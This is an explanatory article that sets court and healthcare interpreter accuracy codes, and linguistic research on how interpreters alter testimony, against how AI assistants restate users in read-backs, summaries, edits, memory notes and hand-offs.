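# Interpreter fidelity norms as a standard for how AI assistants restate users

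## What interpreters and assistants do when they restate someone

Interpreter fidelity is a professional interpreter's duty to restate in another language what a speaker said, without omitting anything, adding anything, or making the speaker sound better or worse. Court interpreters have a stricter duty than most other interpreters because a judge or jury may decide a case on testimony that only the interpreter understood. AI assistants such as ChatGPT also restate what people say when they repeat a request back to the person who made it, tidy an email, summarize a long conversation, or write a note that another person or program acts on. The interpreter's duty is one possible standard for this work.

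Here, the source is the original words, spoken or written. A rendition is the interpreter's version of them in the other language. A restatement is an assistant's paraphrase, summary, edit or record of what a user said or wrote, usually in the same language.

### Interpreting and its modes

Interpreting and translating are separate trades. *Interpreting Terminology* (Hewitt, 1995), a chapter of a handbook for US state courts, defines interpretation as passing a spoken or signed message from one language to another without rehearsal. Translation puts a written text into another language. An interpreter beside a witness has only a few seconds and a notepad, so they can't try several versions of a sentence or correct it the next day, as a translator can.

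Interpreters and assistants both do more than swap words one for one. Interpreters transfer meaning, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Federal Court Interpreter Orientation Manual and Glossary* (2024). Under the Administrative Office of Pennsylvania Courts' *Court Interpreter Manual* (2015), when an idiom has no exact counterpart but the speaker's meaning is clear, the interpreter gives the closest phrase. If the meaning is unclear, the interpreter tells the court and asks permission to question the speaker. A faithful rendition may therefore have a completely different sentence structure from its source.

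Interpreters work in several modes. In consecutive interpreting, the interpreter waits for the speaker to finish a statement and then says it in the other language. In simultaneous interpreting, the interpreter talks at the same time as the speaker, usually a few seconds behind. Sight translation means reading a document in one language and speaking it in another. Summary interpreting means paraphrasing and condensing what the speaker said.

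Whether an interpreter works consecutively or simultaneously depends mostly on who is listening. A defendant who needs to follow the trial hears a simultaneous interpretation, in a whisper or through earphones, and none of the interpretation enters the record, as Hewitt explains. A witness answers questions one at a time, so the interpreter works consecutively, and the English half of the exchange goes into the record.

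American court guidance almost entirely rules out summary interpreting. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts objects that it replaces the speaker's judgment about which parts of a statement matter with the interpreter's. The *Judges' Guide to Standards for Interpreted Proceedings*, from the same handbook as Hewitt's chapter, allows it when a judge finds that a hearing must go on and consents on the record, but never for a witness. This restriction is relevant to assistants because much of what they do with their users' words is summary interpreting within one language.

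Conference interpreters have more freedom than court interpreters. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Guide to Judiciary Policy* (2024) defines them as interpreters who adopt the speaker's delivery, tone and convictions and often adjust the speech. So the strict standard comes from the courtroom setting and the consequences of wording there, not from interpreting in general.

### The first person and the record

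A court interpreter speaks in the first person, as the witness. *Courtroom Interpreting (Spoken Languages)* (2021), from the Washington Court Interpreter Commission, gives the example of a witness who says in Spanish that he saw his aunt. The interpreter should say "I saw my aunt", not "He says he saw his aunt". When interpreters need to speak for themselves, they use the third person, as in "The interpreter cannot hear counsel", so that nobody reading the transcript mistakes their remark for testimony.

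The convention sounds odd to newcomers. *Direct Speech in Legal Settings*, a 2004 position paper from the National Association of Judiciary Interpreters & Translators (NAJIT), gives the reasons for it, one of which is to avoid confusion over pronouns. If a lawyer has the interpreter ask a woman whether she went to Mrs. Smith's house and then says "Was she with anyone?", the interpreter cannot tell whether "she" means the woman or Mrs. Smith.

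Interpreters also use the first person because the third person loses the force of what was said. "I didn't do it. I swear to God I didn't" is an appeal to the listener, while "He says he didn't do it" only reports that appeal. NAJIT adds that in English, "he says" can also suggest that the interpreter has doubts. The third person does the most damage when a defendant pleads guilty. If the interpreter tells the judge "He says he's guilty", the transcript records the interpreter's conclusion instead of the defendant's plea. According to NAJIT, a number of guilty pleas have been set aside for this reason.

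Wording matters this much because the English rendition usually becomes the evidence. The court reporter takes down only the English, and in federal courts the judge generally announces that the interpreter's English, not the witness's own words, is the record. Under *Foreign Language Testimony* (2018), a model instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, even jurors who know the witness's language must accept the interpreter's version and disregard any different meaning, so that every juror considers the same evidence. The Illinois Courts have a similar instruction for foreign-language recordings, under which the English transcript is the evidence and the recorded speech is not.

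Interpreters must correct their own errors, and a judge who finds a serious one can amend the record, but someone has to notice the error first. Without a sound recording, neither the trial judge nor an appeal court can compare the interpretation with the witness's original words. The *Judges' Guide to Standards for Interpreted Proceedings* therefore recommends taping interpreted testimony, especially in capital cases and when the interpreter is not certified.

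### The occasions on which an assistant restates a user

Suppose a man who has hired a van types this to the hire company's assistant: "I think the brakes were kinda soft, maybe since Tuesday, but I ain't no mechanic." His message may be restated several times before anyone looks at the van.

The earliest restatement is likely to be a read-back, which the assistant shows the user for confirmation before it does anything. For example, the assistant might ask whether the user wants to report soft brakes and swap the van. Read-backs are short and appear just below the user's own message on the screen.

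After a chat ends, the assistant may write a summary of it. Sometimes the summary is to help the user remember what they agreed to, but often it is for the company's file.

He may also write a letter of complaint and ask the assistant to edit the draft. Such requests are common. According to figures from the study *How People Use ChatGPT*, as cited by National Review, writing made up about 40% of work-related ChatGPT messages in June 2025, and about two-thirds of writing messages asked for changes to text the user had supplied. The two-thirds includes translation and critique as well as editing. An edited letter is closer to first-person rendition than any other restatement an assistant produces, because it goes out under the man's name with "I" in it, and the reader will take every word for his.

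Stored memory, the notes about a user that an assistant draws on in later conversations, is less visible. ChatGPT can use both details that the user has asked it to remember and information from past chats, according to OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*. Since OpenAI changed the system in June 2026, ChatGPT has updated memories automatically and produced a memory summary that users can review, the technology site Thurrott reported. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* describes a background process, which OpenAI calls "dreaming", that selects memories from the chat history without users having to save each one. A passing remark can therefore become a stored note about the user. That note can remain even after the user deletes the chat it came from, according to OpenAI's help pages.

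An assistant may also restate the user when it hands the job to a person at the garage or to another program, such as one that schedules repairs. The recipient may get the whole conversation, but often gets only a note like "Customer reports soft brakes since Tuesday." The note describes the user in the third person, which is the "he says" form that court interpreters avoid, with "reports" in place of "says".

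### Four kinds of change

A restatement can depart from its source in four basic ways. The driver's sentence shows each of them, one at a time.

| Change | "I think the brakes were kinda soft, maybe since Tuesday, but I ain't no mechanic" becomes |
|---|---|
| Omission | "I think the brakes were kinda soft, maybe since Tuesday." |
| Addition | "I think the brakes were kinda soft, maybe since Tuesday, and it scared me, but I ain't no mechanic." |
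| Substitution | "I think the brakes were kinda worn, maybe since Tuesday, but I ain't no mechanic." |
| Shift of style | "I believe the brakes were somewhat soft, possibly since Tuesday, although I am not a mechanic." |

The omission drops his warning that he is no expert. The addition gives him a fear he never mentioned. The substitution replaces "soft", which describes how a pedal feels, with "worn", a diagnosis he said he wasn't qualified to make. In real restatements these changes tend to occur together, and a shift of style rarely occurs without another change.

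The last row of the table keeps every fact and every doubt but changes the register, the level of formality and education that a way of speaking suggests. As a result, a different sort of man seems to be talking. The glossary on Interpres, an interpreter-training site, sorts register into levels such as colloquial, neutral and formal. Court interpreters have to preserve register in both directions. Under the Pennsylvania manual, an interpreter reading out in English a handwritten letter by a defendant with little schooling should keep the simple language and grammatical mistakes. A learned legal document from abroad should still sound learned.

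A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim. The driver uses three, "I think", "kinda" and "maybe", and his remark about not being a mechanic has a similar effect. Hedges are easy to lose in a restatement because they seem to carry no information. Without those three, the restatement would still mention the brakes, the softness and Tuesday, so a person checking the facts would find nothing missing, but it would no longer show how sure he was.

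A restatement that drops the hedges and raises the register might read "The brakes had been soft since Tuesday." This is an "improvement", meaning a change that makes a speaker sound more fluent, certain, polite or educated than the source, whether or not he gains by it. Suppose he ran the van into a gatepost on Thursday and the company wants to know why he was still driving it. His own sentence describes a vague impression, perhaps one he pieced together afterwards, but the improved sentence reads like an admission that he had known about a fault for two days.

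People often ask assistants to improve their writing. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* includes the sample request "Rewrite this email to make it more formal", and an assistant that kept the email's register would have failed at the task. But a request for formality is not obviously a request for certainty. The formal version in the table kept all the driver's doubts, so a rewrite can make text more formal without making it more certain, though a quick one may well do both.

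### Why the user often cannot check

People who speak through an interpreter cannot check the rendition, because each side understands only half of what is said. Users and assistants mostly share a language, so when an assistant reads a request back before acting, the user can easily compare it with what he wrote and object. He will probably check a date more carefully than whether a "maybe" was dropped.

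With an edit he also has both texts, but he has to compare them line by line, and if a sentence reads better than his own, he has little reason to check what it lost. Stored memory is harder to inspect. ChatGPT's memory summary shows him some of it. But in *How Does ChatGPT Decide Which Memories to Retrieve?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, another user, citing the company's FAQ, explained to chiemi_baba that the summary is a high-level synthesis that need not include every memory. A detail may therefore be missing from the summary and still be stored. If he has deleted the original chat, he can compare the note only with his own recollection.

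When a summary or hand-off goes to someone else, the user may have no chance to correct it. A mechanic who reads "Customer reports soft brakes since Tuesday" has no particular reason to wonder how the customer put it, and the customer, who knows what he said, never sees the note. If anyone does compare the two, it will probably be after a dispute has started, and only if the company kept the chat.

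## What interpreter codes require

Listeners can rarely check an interpretation against the original, so courts and professional bodies regulate interpreters. Their rules on accuracy are usually a sentence or two long, and much of the useful detail is in the commentary.

Contract interpreters in US federal courts work under the U.S. Courts' *Standards for Performance and Professional Responsibility for Contract Court Interpreters*. State courts make their own rules, which they can base on the *Model Code of Professional Responsibility for Interpreters in the Judiciary*, from the same handbook as Hewitt's chapter. *Florida Court Interpreter Rule 14.310* follows the Model Code almost word for word, with two additions. The New Jersey Supreme Court's *Code of Professional Conduct for Interpreters, Transliterators, and Translators* (1994) has its own wording.

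The leading code in Australia comes from the Australian Institute of Interpreters and Translators, AUSIT (2012). It applies in clinics and business meetings as well as in court, and candidates for national certification must show they know it. AUSIT began reviewing the code in August 2025 but has not announced a release date for a new version.

| Code | Who must follow it | What they may not do to the message |
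|---|---|---|
| U.S. Courts | Contract interpreters in federal courts | Alter it, omit from it, add to it, explain it |
| Model Code | Interpreters in states that adopt it | The same |
| Florida rule | Florida court interpreters | The same, and also summarize it |
| New Jersey Supreme Court | Interpreters and translators whom the state judiciary employs or hires | Embellish it, omit from it, explain it |
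| AUSIT | AUSIT members, and others whose agencies require it | Alter it, omit from it, add to it, distort it, soften it, strengthen it |

### Altering, omitting and adding

The commentary in the Model Code requires interpreters to preserve every element of information in the source, including answers that miss the question, obscenities and incoherent rambling. They must also keep the speaker's mistakes. If a witness says "Tuesday" when everyone in the room knows it was Wednesday, the interpreter says "Tuesday". AUSIT members must also pass on obvious untruths.

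Loiacono (2023), in *The Recommended National Standards for Working with Interpreters in Australian Courts*, says that interpreters must also interpret retractions and remarks addressed to them, such as "Don't say that". If a witness asks the interpreter to leave out a comment, the court will hear both the comment and the request.

An interpreter may be tempted to leave out material that a jury needs. A rambling answer could come from a confused witness or an evasive one, and jurors can't judge which if the interpreter gives them only the part that answered the question.

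Florida's rule explicitly bans summarizing. A summary nearly always omits something, but naming it separately rules out the excuse that a shorter version with all the main points is still complete. The committee notes also list ambiguities among the things an interpreter must keep, which is sometimes impossible. The Spanish word "su" can mean "his", "her", "their" or "your", and English has no equally vague word. When a witness says "su coche" without making clear whose car it was, the interpreter has to ask, because any of the English words would give the court a detail that the witness may not have given.

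None of these codes requires a word-for-word rendition. The Model Code rejects literal versions that distort the meaning, and interpreters in New Jersey aim for the "closest natural equivalent". A literal version can also misrepresent the speaker's manner. Loiacono, drawing on work by Hayes and Hale, notes that a tone that is neutral in one language may sound aggressive in another, and that politeness may come across as evasion.

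Lawyers have been slow to accept that accurate interpreting is not literal translation. Mikkelson (1998), in *Towards a Redefinition of the Role of the Court Interpreter*, reports that many people take the courts' "verbatim requirement" to mean literal translation. According to Mikkelson, it requires the interpreter to account for every word and every other element of meaning. In one of Mikkelson's examples, a witness answering in a foreign language starts to speak, breaks off, says the equivalent of "I don't know" and "I suppose", and only then says they think they saw the man. Mikkelson rejects "I think I saw him there" as a rendition of this answer. It keeps "I think" but drops the false start, the "I suppose" and an outright "I don't know", so the witness sounds much surer than they were.

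### Level of language, emotion and force

The accuracy rule for federal interpreters requires them to preserve "the level of language used". The Model Code's equivalent phrase, "style or register", appears only in the commentary. The difference probably matters little in practice, because the commentary includes register in the meaning that interpreters must preserve.

Emotion is harder to regulate, because an interpreter who acts out a witness's distress can easily look ridiculous or partisan. Under the Model Code, interpreters convey the speaker's emotional emphasis without mimicking the emotion or dramatic gestures. The New Jersey Supreme Court set a tighter limit, under which interpreters convey emphasis and tone only as far as necessary to get the message across. Sign language interpreters are an exception, since facial expressions and body movements are part of the language. Under the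 Model Code, they should use both and make sure that nobody in court mistakes them for the interpreter's own reactions.

Jurors lose fairly little when an interpreter is restrained, because they can see for themselves that the witness is crying. But someone who reads an assistant's note about a user sees only the note.

AUSIT members may not soften or strengthen a message. The AUSIT code lists this ban under impartiality as well as in its rules for interpreting, so it evidently treats changing a message's force as a way of taking sides, even when the interpreter only wants to keep the peace. If an interpreter turns an insult into a mild complaint, the person insulted doesn't find out what the other party thinks of them.

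The same code has a narrower rule for hesitations, incoherence and unclear statements. Interpreters keep these in specific contexts, such as court hearings and psychometric assessments, where somebody is judging the speaker partly by how they talk. This implies that an interpreter in an ordinary meeting may leave out some of the stumbling.

That freedom doesn't extend to hedges. The van driver's "maybe since Tuesday" limits what he is claiming, so an interpreter who dropped the "maybe" would strengthen the claim, which AUSIT forbids in every setting. But an "um" before "Tuesday" might show that the driver was unsure or just that he was thinking, and outside a courtroom the interpreter could probably leave it out.

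### Explaining, asking and correcting

Interpreters may not point out or explain a misunderstanding on their own initiative, even though they are often the first in the room to notice it. According to Mikkelson, an interpreter who tells a lawyer that the witness has not understood, or who explains a custom from the witness's country, becomes a witness. Under the Model Code, interpreters can ask the court's permission to explain an interpreting problem, such as a term with no direct equivalent. They can translate a form for someone filling it in, but they can't explain its purpose.

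An interpreter who guesses at a speaker's meaning may change the message without anyone knowing. The Model Code allows interpreters to speak up when they can't understand or express something, or when they need a speaker to slow down, repeat or rephrase. The U.S. Courts standards more generally require interpreters to report any reservation about their ability to do the job. Under Australia's AUSIT code, interpreters who ask for clarification also tell everyone present what is happening. Otherwise the other party would be left watching a conversation they can't understand.

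In New Jersey, interpreters make their own remarks in a "secondary role". They may take on this role only as far as accuracy requires, and they must make clear that they are speaking for themselves. The state's Supreme Court applied the same idea to written translation, where a translator may add an explanation if the reader can tell that it came from the translator.

Translators under the AUSIT code must also tell the client about ambiguities, factual inaccuracies and language errors in the source that affect the translation, unless the document has to be an exact, certified reproduction. An assistant editing a letter is in much the same position. It has the whole text in front of it and can easily ask the user about a doubtful date, so it has little excuse for changing one without telling them.

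Both the U.S. Courts standards and the Model Code require interpreters to correct any of their own errors that they discover during the proceeding. Neither sets a threshold of seriousness, so interpreters must correct small errors too, even if that means interrupting.

Accuracy also depends on other people in the courtroom. The second edition of the Recommended National Standards, which Australia's Judicial Council on Cultural Diversity launched in April 2022, is addressed to judges, courts and lawyers as well as interpreters. Loiacono lists measures that cost little or nothing, such as giving interpreters the relevant documents in advance, letting them take breaks and questioning witnesses in plain English. If a witness talks too fast, Loiacono expects the judge to slow them down. The standards are recommendations that each court can adapt, and Queensland Courts' *Working with Interpreters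 in Courts and Tribunals* sets out the version followed in that state.

### Equal footing

According to the Model Code commentary, the accuracy rule is meant to make the English record reflect precisely what the speaker said and to put the speaker on an equal footing with people who understand English. The New Jersey Supreme Court likewise wanted court users who face a language barrier to be in the same position as similar people who don't. Loiacono describes the Australian aim in nearly the same terms.

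According to a footnote in the Model Code, a non-English speaker should understand as much as an English speaker of the same education and intelligence. Mikkelson gives the example of an illiterate defendant from the mountains of Laos. He should understand about as much of the hearing as an illiterate American from somewhere equally remote, which is "perhaps, not very much". If the interpreter simplified the judge's words for him, he would have an advantage that the American doesn't get.

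Interpreters have to keep a witness's register so that the witness is on an equal footing with one who speaks English. An interpreter who improves the witness's grammar may be trying to help, but an English-speaking witness with the same schooling gets no such help. Equal footing therefore rules out improving the testimony as well as damaging it, whatever the interpreter's motive.

For an assistant working in one language, equal footing would mean leaving the user in the same position as if the recipient had read his own words. The driver should make the same impression on the mechanic as if the mechanic had read "kinda soft" in the original message. This comparison is easier to make than the interpreter's, which requires imagining an equivalent speaker of another language.

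In court, equal footing can conflict with the ban on explanation. Mikkelson points out that some languages, such as Hmong, which many refugees from Laos speak, have no established terms for "constitutional rights" or "district attorney". The interpreter has to coin a phrase, and the defendant may still not know what it refers to because nothing in his experience corresponds to it. Even an American with no schooling has probably heard of a district attorney. An exact rendition can therefore leave the defendant worse off than the English speaker he is supposed to be on equal footing with, and the interpreter isn't allowed to give an explanation that might help. That ban is also hard to reconcile with the instruction to use language the defendant understands. Mikkelson concluded that the interpreter's role needed a new definition.

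### The conduit model and its critics

The court codes are based on the conduit model, the view that an interpreter should pass messages on and take no other part in the exchange. (The section on courts covers the similarly named language conduit rule, which is a point of US evidence law.) All the codes in the table depart from the model by letting interpreters speak up in some circumstances. But the default in court is to stay out of the way, and the Model Code tells interpreters to be "as unobtrusive as possible".

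*Improving interpreters’ normative ethics discourse by imparting principled-reasoning through case analysis* (Dean and Pollard, 2022) cites Cecilia Wadensjö's 1992 research and three decades of later studies, which repeatedly found that, in practice, interpreters outside the courtroom are neither mechanical nor uninvolved. They adapt to the situation, and part of their work is managing the conversation.

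A rule can be right even if interpreters often depart from it. Dean and Pollard accept this, and complain that researchers have mostly described what interpreters do without asking whether it was justified. They are also unimpressed by the usual replacements for "conduit", such as "advocate" or "cultural broker". These are also metaphors, and like "conduit", they don't help an interpreter decide whether to interrupt a doctor.

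Their alternative is to judge a decision by its consequences, using four principles from medical ethics: avoid harm, do good, treat people fairly and respect their right to decide for themselves. Dean describes interpreting at a hospital for a pregnant deaf woman whose doctor was about to prescribe ibuprofen. Dean knew from earlier appointments that the drug could harm a fetus, but neither the doctor nor the patient seemed to notice the problem. She tried to alert the patient by raising her eyebrows and switching from the first person to the third. When that failed, she asked the doctor, "Did you say you were prescribing ibuprofen?" and the doctor tore up the prescription.

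In another case, a deaf patient in severe pain during a procedure was grabbing at nearby objects and knocked a container off a table that also held sterile instruments. The interpreter, whom Dean calls Ellen, held the patient's hand until the procedure was over. When Ellen described this on a training course, other interpreters asked whether she had been interpreting at the time and whether a nurse could have held the patient's hand instead. None of them began with what had happened to the patient. To Dean and Pollard, these questions show how interpreters trained on prohibitions think.

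Both decisions seem right to me as an outsider would judge them, but they establish less than a general case for outcomes over rules.

 

Dean happened to be right about ibuprofen. An interpreter with a mistaken belief about a drug could have stepped in just as confidently, and a few cases can't show how often interpreters judge well. Dean also phrased her question to the doctor as a request for clarification, although she had heard him clearly. An open warning would have better followed the rule that interpreters make clear when they are speaking for themselves.

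Courts have particular reasons to want a strict rule. One is that the rendition becomes the only permanent record, a point Mikkelson quotes from a 1991 work by González and colleagues. Loiacono adds that accuracy matters more in legal proceedings than elsewhere because people's rights and obligations are at stake.

Judging interpreters by outcomes raises a further problem in court. A doctor and a patient generally both want the patient to get better, so an interpreter can ask what would serve that goal, but a prosecutor and a defendant want opposite results. An interpreter who aimed for the best outcome of a trial would first have to decide who ought to win, which is the job of the judge or jury.

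The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because the conduit model requires interpreters both to leave the message unchanged and to do nothing else. Neither Dean nor Ellen changed anyone's message to get a better result. Their cases are evidence against the second requirement, so someone could fully accept them and still insist on an exact rendition.

### The revised healthcare code

The National Council on Interpreting in Health Care (NCIHC), a US body, has built the outcome approach into a revision of its code. In its *Introduction to the Revised Code*, the council thanks Dean for her influence and classes healthcare interpreting as a "practice profession", like nursing or teaching, that requires judgment in situations that are hard to standardize. It adds that the code is not "a list of rigid rules to be blindly obeyed".

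The revision still appears to be a draft. On its website for the revision, the council uses the heading *National Code of Ethics for Interpreters in Health Care (Revision Draft)* and thanks readers for feedback that will help shape the final version. The agenda for a September 2026 congress (NCIHC, 2026) lists a session on the revised code but does not describe the code as final. On December 3, 2026, the NCIHC home page had no announcement that the council had adopted it.

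NCIHC's *National Standards of Practice for Interpreters in Health Care* (2005) defines the purpose of accuracy as letting the other parties "know precisely what each speaker has said". The draft set out in NCIHC's *Accuracy and Completeness* changes that purpose to making communication possible between a patient and a provider who don't share a language or a cultural context. Someone can know precisely what a doctor said and still not understand it, so interpreters must do more to meet the new objective.

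The duties under that heading have changed less. Interpreters still may not add, omit, distort or substitute ideas, and they must repeat remarks that seem redundant, irrelevant or rude. They must also convey formality and tone, considering the message's context and purpose. The draft differs most clearly from the court codes on errors. Court interpreters must correct any error they discover, while healthcare interpreters under the draft assess when and how to correct errors that affect the meaning or the participants' goals. Presumably, they could leave a trivial error uncorrected or wait for a better moment to make a correction.

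Interpreters rely more on judgment about outcomes when deciding whether to step in. The December 2025 version of NCIHC's *Supplements* gives the example of an interpreter who wonders whether a patient should be taking two blood thinners. The interpreter asks the provider whether it is safe and interprets the question for the patient, so that both know what is going on. This resembles Dean's ibuprofen case, except that the interpreter raises the concern openly. Direct advocacy, in which the interpreter speaks up on someone's behalf, is a last resort for imminent harm that nothing else has dealt with.

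Another example in the NCIHC supplements involves a surgeon who was brusque, even rude. The interpreter conveyed the tone and eventually asked the patient whether to say something about it. The patient said no, because surgical skill mattered more to them than manners, and the interpreter didn't raise it. Interpreting accurately also allowed the interpreter to respect the patient's wishes, because the patient would never have had that choice if the interpreter had softened the surgeon's words from the start out of kindness.

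Interpreter codes may not always put fidelity first. NCIHC's *Core Values* lists it alongside doing good, avoiding harm and autonomy, and *Ethical Concepts* has interpreters weigh conflicts between values against the best outcome they could hope for. Taken alone, that would let an interpreter argue for softening a grim prognosis. The more specific standards suggest otherwise, since they forbid distorting messages or manipulating them to steer patients toward a particular choice. But the draft does not state outright that fidelity wins when the values conflict.

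## How interpreters change testimony

Since the early 1980s, linguists have recorded interpreters at work and compared what they say with what the original speaker said. Interpreters mostly keep the facts that a witness gives but often make the witness sound better or worse. Most of the recordings come from courts, because anyone can attend a trial, while police interviews and lawyers' meetings with clients are confidential. Nearly all the large collections pair Spanish with English.

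### Longer answers, extra hedges and shifted blame

Susan Berk-Seligson, an American linguist, made the first large collection of recordings of interpreted court proceedings. She spent seven months in federal, state and municipal courts and taped 114 hours of proceedings, as she explains in *The Bilingual Courtroom*. The Australian interpreter and researcher Sandra Hale reports in her review of the field, *Themes and methodological issues in Court Interpreting research*, that the tapes include 18 interpreters. To study style, Berk-Seligson compared the testimony of 27 witnesses with the versions given by six of those interpreters.

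The interpreters tended to add hedges, hesitations, polite forms of address and explanations. They also used full forms, such as "did not" instead of "didn't". Hedges, hesitations and polite forms are typical of powerless style, a way of speaking that listeners tend to find less convincing. In one exchange Hale reproduces, a lawyer asked what kind of house it was and the defendant answered "Es una casa chica" ("It's a small house"). The interpreter said, "Well, it's a small house."

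The change is only one word, but English speakers often put "well" before a reply that disagrees with the question or only partly answers it. The defendant had answered plainly, but in English he seemed to have a reservation.

Berk-Seligson also found that English renditions of Spanish answers were longer than the originals, though they should have been shorter because Spanish usually needs more words to say the same thing. The doctoral thesis *Legal Interpreters' Self perceptions of their Roles and Responsibilities* gives an example from her data. A lawyer asked whether a man had a beard at the time, and the witness's answer amounted to "yes, he did". The interpreter said, "Yes, he did have a beard." The longer answer is just as true, but it sounds more definite, as if the witness were describing the man and not just agreeing with the lawyer.

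Interpreters also added and dropped polite forms. In an example from the Open University, a witness says "No" and the interpreter says "No, sir." Berk-Seligson noticed interpreters adding such terms when speaking to the judge, the person in the room with the most power over their reputation. Sometimes the witness politely addressed the interpreter instead of the lawyer. When a witness answers a male lawyer with "sí, señora," the female interpreter must either change it to "Yes, sir" or leave the courtesy out.

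Changes to verbs can move blame from one person to another. A Spanish speaker can say "se rompió el vaso", roughly "the glass broke", without suggesting that anyone broke it. If an interpreter renders this as "he broke the glass", the witness has accused someone. An interpreter could also turn an accusation into an accident. Berk-Seligson devotes a chapter to such changes and concludes that they can increase or reduce the blame in testimony. Norton Tooby's *Criminal Defense of Immigrants*, a manual for defense lawyers, includes switches between active and passive verbs in its list of interpreter errors.

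In some languages, such as Korean, speakers often leave out the subject of a sentence, as in "hit him" with no word for who did the hitting, and the interpreter has to decide how to handle the gap. *Legal Interpreters’ Self perceptions* describes how court interpreters in a study by Jieun Lee did this. One used the passive, which could give the impression that the witness was hiding who was responsible. Another asked the witness what they meant without telling the court. A third supplied "they" or "someone" and told the court about the difficulty, and was the only one of the three who came close to what the codes require.

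### Formal in English, casual in Spanish

Interpreters also change a speaker's register. Hale (1997), in *The treatment of register variation in court interpreting*, analysed eleven hours of testimony from four Australian Local Court cases. The interpreters tended to be more formal than the original speaker when they spoke English and less formal when they spoke Spanish. This made witnesses seem better educated to the court, and lawyers seem more approachable to witnesses, than they really were.

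When an interpreter lowers the register of a question, it can affect what the witness says next. In examples that Hale and the linguist John Gibbons published in 1999, an interpreter replaced "events" with a phrase meaning "what happened" and shortened "the year 1993" to "93". In another example, the interpreter addressed the witness too familiarly, and the witness replied in colloquial words and with a first name instead of a title and surname. Hale and Gibbons attributed the casual tone of the answers to the interpreter's wording. An English-speaking listener, who heard only the lawyer's formal question, could easily have blamed the witness.

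The same pattern appears in sign language interpreting. Brennan, whose work Hale summarizes, studied three interpreters between English and British Sign Language in Scottish courts. They signed "think" for "assume", "problems" for "effects" and "trouble" for "incident", and when they spoke English for a deaf witness, they turned casual signing into formal English. Most of the three had no training and a limited command of one of the languages, so the study is weak evidence about professionals. But the Spanish interpreters in the large court studies were relatively competent, and most worked in places that required them to pass an exam.

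### Polishing one witness and weakening another

Berk-Seligson's interpreters mostly added features of powerless style, which make a speaker sound weaker, but Hale's later work found changes in both directions. *How faithfully do court interpreters render the style of non-English speaking witnesses* (Hale, 2002) found that interpreters tended to get the content of answers right but constantly altered the style, "either favourably or detrimentally".

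Hale's *The Discourse of Court Interpreting* (2004), the fullest version of this research, covers 17 Local Court cases in New South Wales and 1,379 answers. The renditions had considerably more hesitations and grammatical errors than the Spanish originals, but considerably fewer repetitions, fillers, hedges and false starts. Some interpreters consistently added features of powerless style, others consistently removed them, and the rest did both with no obvious pattern. Hale concluded that the interpreters weren't trying to copy the witnesses' style.

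The linguist Philipp Angermeyer, who reviewed the book, reports that the interpreters on average used no more powerless features than the witnesses did. But that average can hide changes to individual testimony. If a witness says "maybe" twice and the interpreter drops both and says "um" twice, the count stays the same, but the witness's claim becomes firmer and sounds less confident. The average also doesn't show whether a particular witness had an interpreter who always added hesitations.

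Angermeyer (2005), in *Forensic Ling/Discourse*, doubts some of Hale's numbers. Hale did not test the courtroom counts for statistical significance, and some of the "errors" she found in witnesses' Spanish are ordinary features of non-standard varieties. Angermeyer also disagrees with her view that interpreters should copy a witness's style, errors included. Listeners judge people who speak non-standard varieties unfairly, and in his view an interpreter who imitates such speech contributes to that unfair judgment.

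That objection is fair when an interpreter invents bad grammar to suggest a lack of schooling. It is weaker when an interpreter keeps a hedge, because a hedge is part of the claim as well as the style. Interpreters also cannot avoid the problem by leaving style out, since any English sentence suggests some level of education.

An interpreter can also make a witness sound more evasive, as happened in the 1995 murder trial of O.J. Simpson. Rosa Lopez, a Spanish-speaking defense witness, was about to leave the country, and a lawyer suggested that she had not made a reservation. She answered "No", then said that she was going to make one as soon as she left the court. The interpreter left out the "No" and began, "But I will make it as soon as I leave here," so in English Lopez appeared to dodge a point she had conceded immediately.

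She then said she wasn't going to call at one in the morning. The researchers Ian Mason and Miranda Stewart, whose transcript Hale quotes, read this as a jab at the lawyer for asking something unreasonable. They suggest "I'm hardly going to phone at one in the morning" as a closer translation. The interpreter said "I can't call at 1:00 in the morning because the airlines are closed", which turns the jab into an explanation. Parts of Lopez's Spanish are inaudible, so she may have mentioned the airlines herself. The judge replaced an interpreter after challenges to the translation of an earlier day's testimony, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Translations Can Complicate Trials* (1995).

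An untrained interpreter may soften a message much more. In another of Mason and Stewart's examples, an Italian-speaking father told his daughter, who was interpreting for him, to call the other man an idiot. She said, "My father won't accept your offer." She had correctly worked out what the insult meant for the negotiation, but she left out the insult.

### What happens to the lawyer's questions

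Testimony depends on questions as well as answers, and lawyers word their questions carefully. In cross-examination they often use leading questions, which push the witness toward a particular reply. One lawyer said, "You made a report about this incident, did you not?" The interpreter's Spanish meant "Did you make a report about this incident?" The interpreter had replaced a statement that challenged the witness to deny it with a simple request for information.

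Hale compares three counts of how Spanish interpreters handled courtroom questions. One is by Rigney, who used Lopez's testimony. In the table, "tag" means an ending like "did you not?" or "isn't it?"

| Researcher | Questions | Interpreters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berk-Seligson | 504 leading questions | 1 | About half inaccurate, with the leading part dropped or its force changed |
| Rigney | 964 questions to Lopez | 1 | 40.4% changed in content or force |
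| Hale | 1,957 questions | 13 | Tags left out 52% of the time |

Berk-Seligson's and Rigney's figures each come from a single interpreter, so Hale's 52% is the best guide to interpreters in general. It is not an error rate, though, because some English tags express sarcastic suspicion, and a Spanish tag would turn them into real questions. In those cases, Hale thinks it is better to drop the tag and start with "Así que" ("So").

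An interpreter may have to reverse a word to preserve the meaning. In an Australian case, a lawyer asked an Aboriginal witness, "But the old man didn't go in the boat, did he?" The witness said "Yes", meaning that the statement was correct and the man had not gone. When two languages have different rules for answering negative questions, an interpreter may have to translate "yes" as "no". Researchers who compared only the words would count that as a serious error, so they have to judge meaning before they can count errors.

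### Errors in clinics

Medical researchers have focused more on wrong information than on style. In 2003 the pediatrician Glenn Flores and colleagues published *Errors in Medical Interpretation and Their Potential Clinical Consequences in Pediatric Encounters*, based on recordings of 13 visits by Spanish-speaking families. They counted 396 errors, about 31 per visit, and sorted them into five categories.

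| Error | What the interpreter does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Leaves out something the speaker said | 52% |
| False fluency | Uses a wrong word, or one that doesn't exist | 16% |
| Substitution | Replaces what was said with something else | 13% |
| Editorialization | Gives a personal view as if it were the speaker's | 10% |
| Addition | Adds something the speaker didn't say | 8% |

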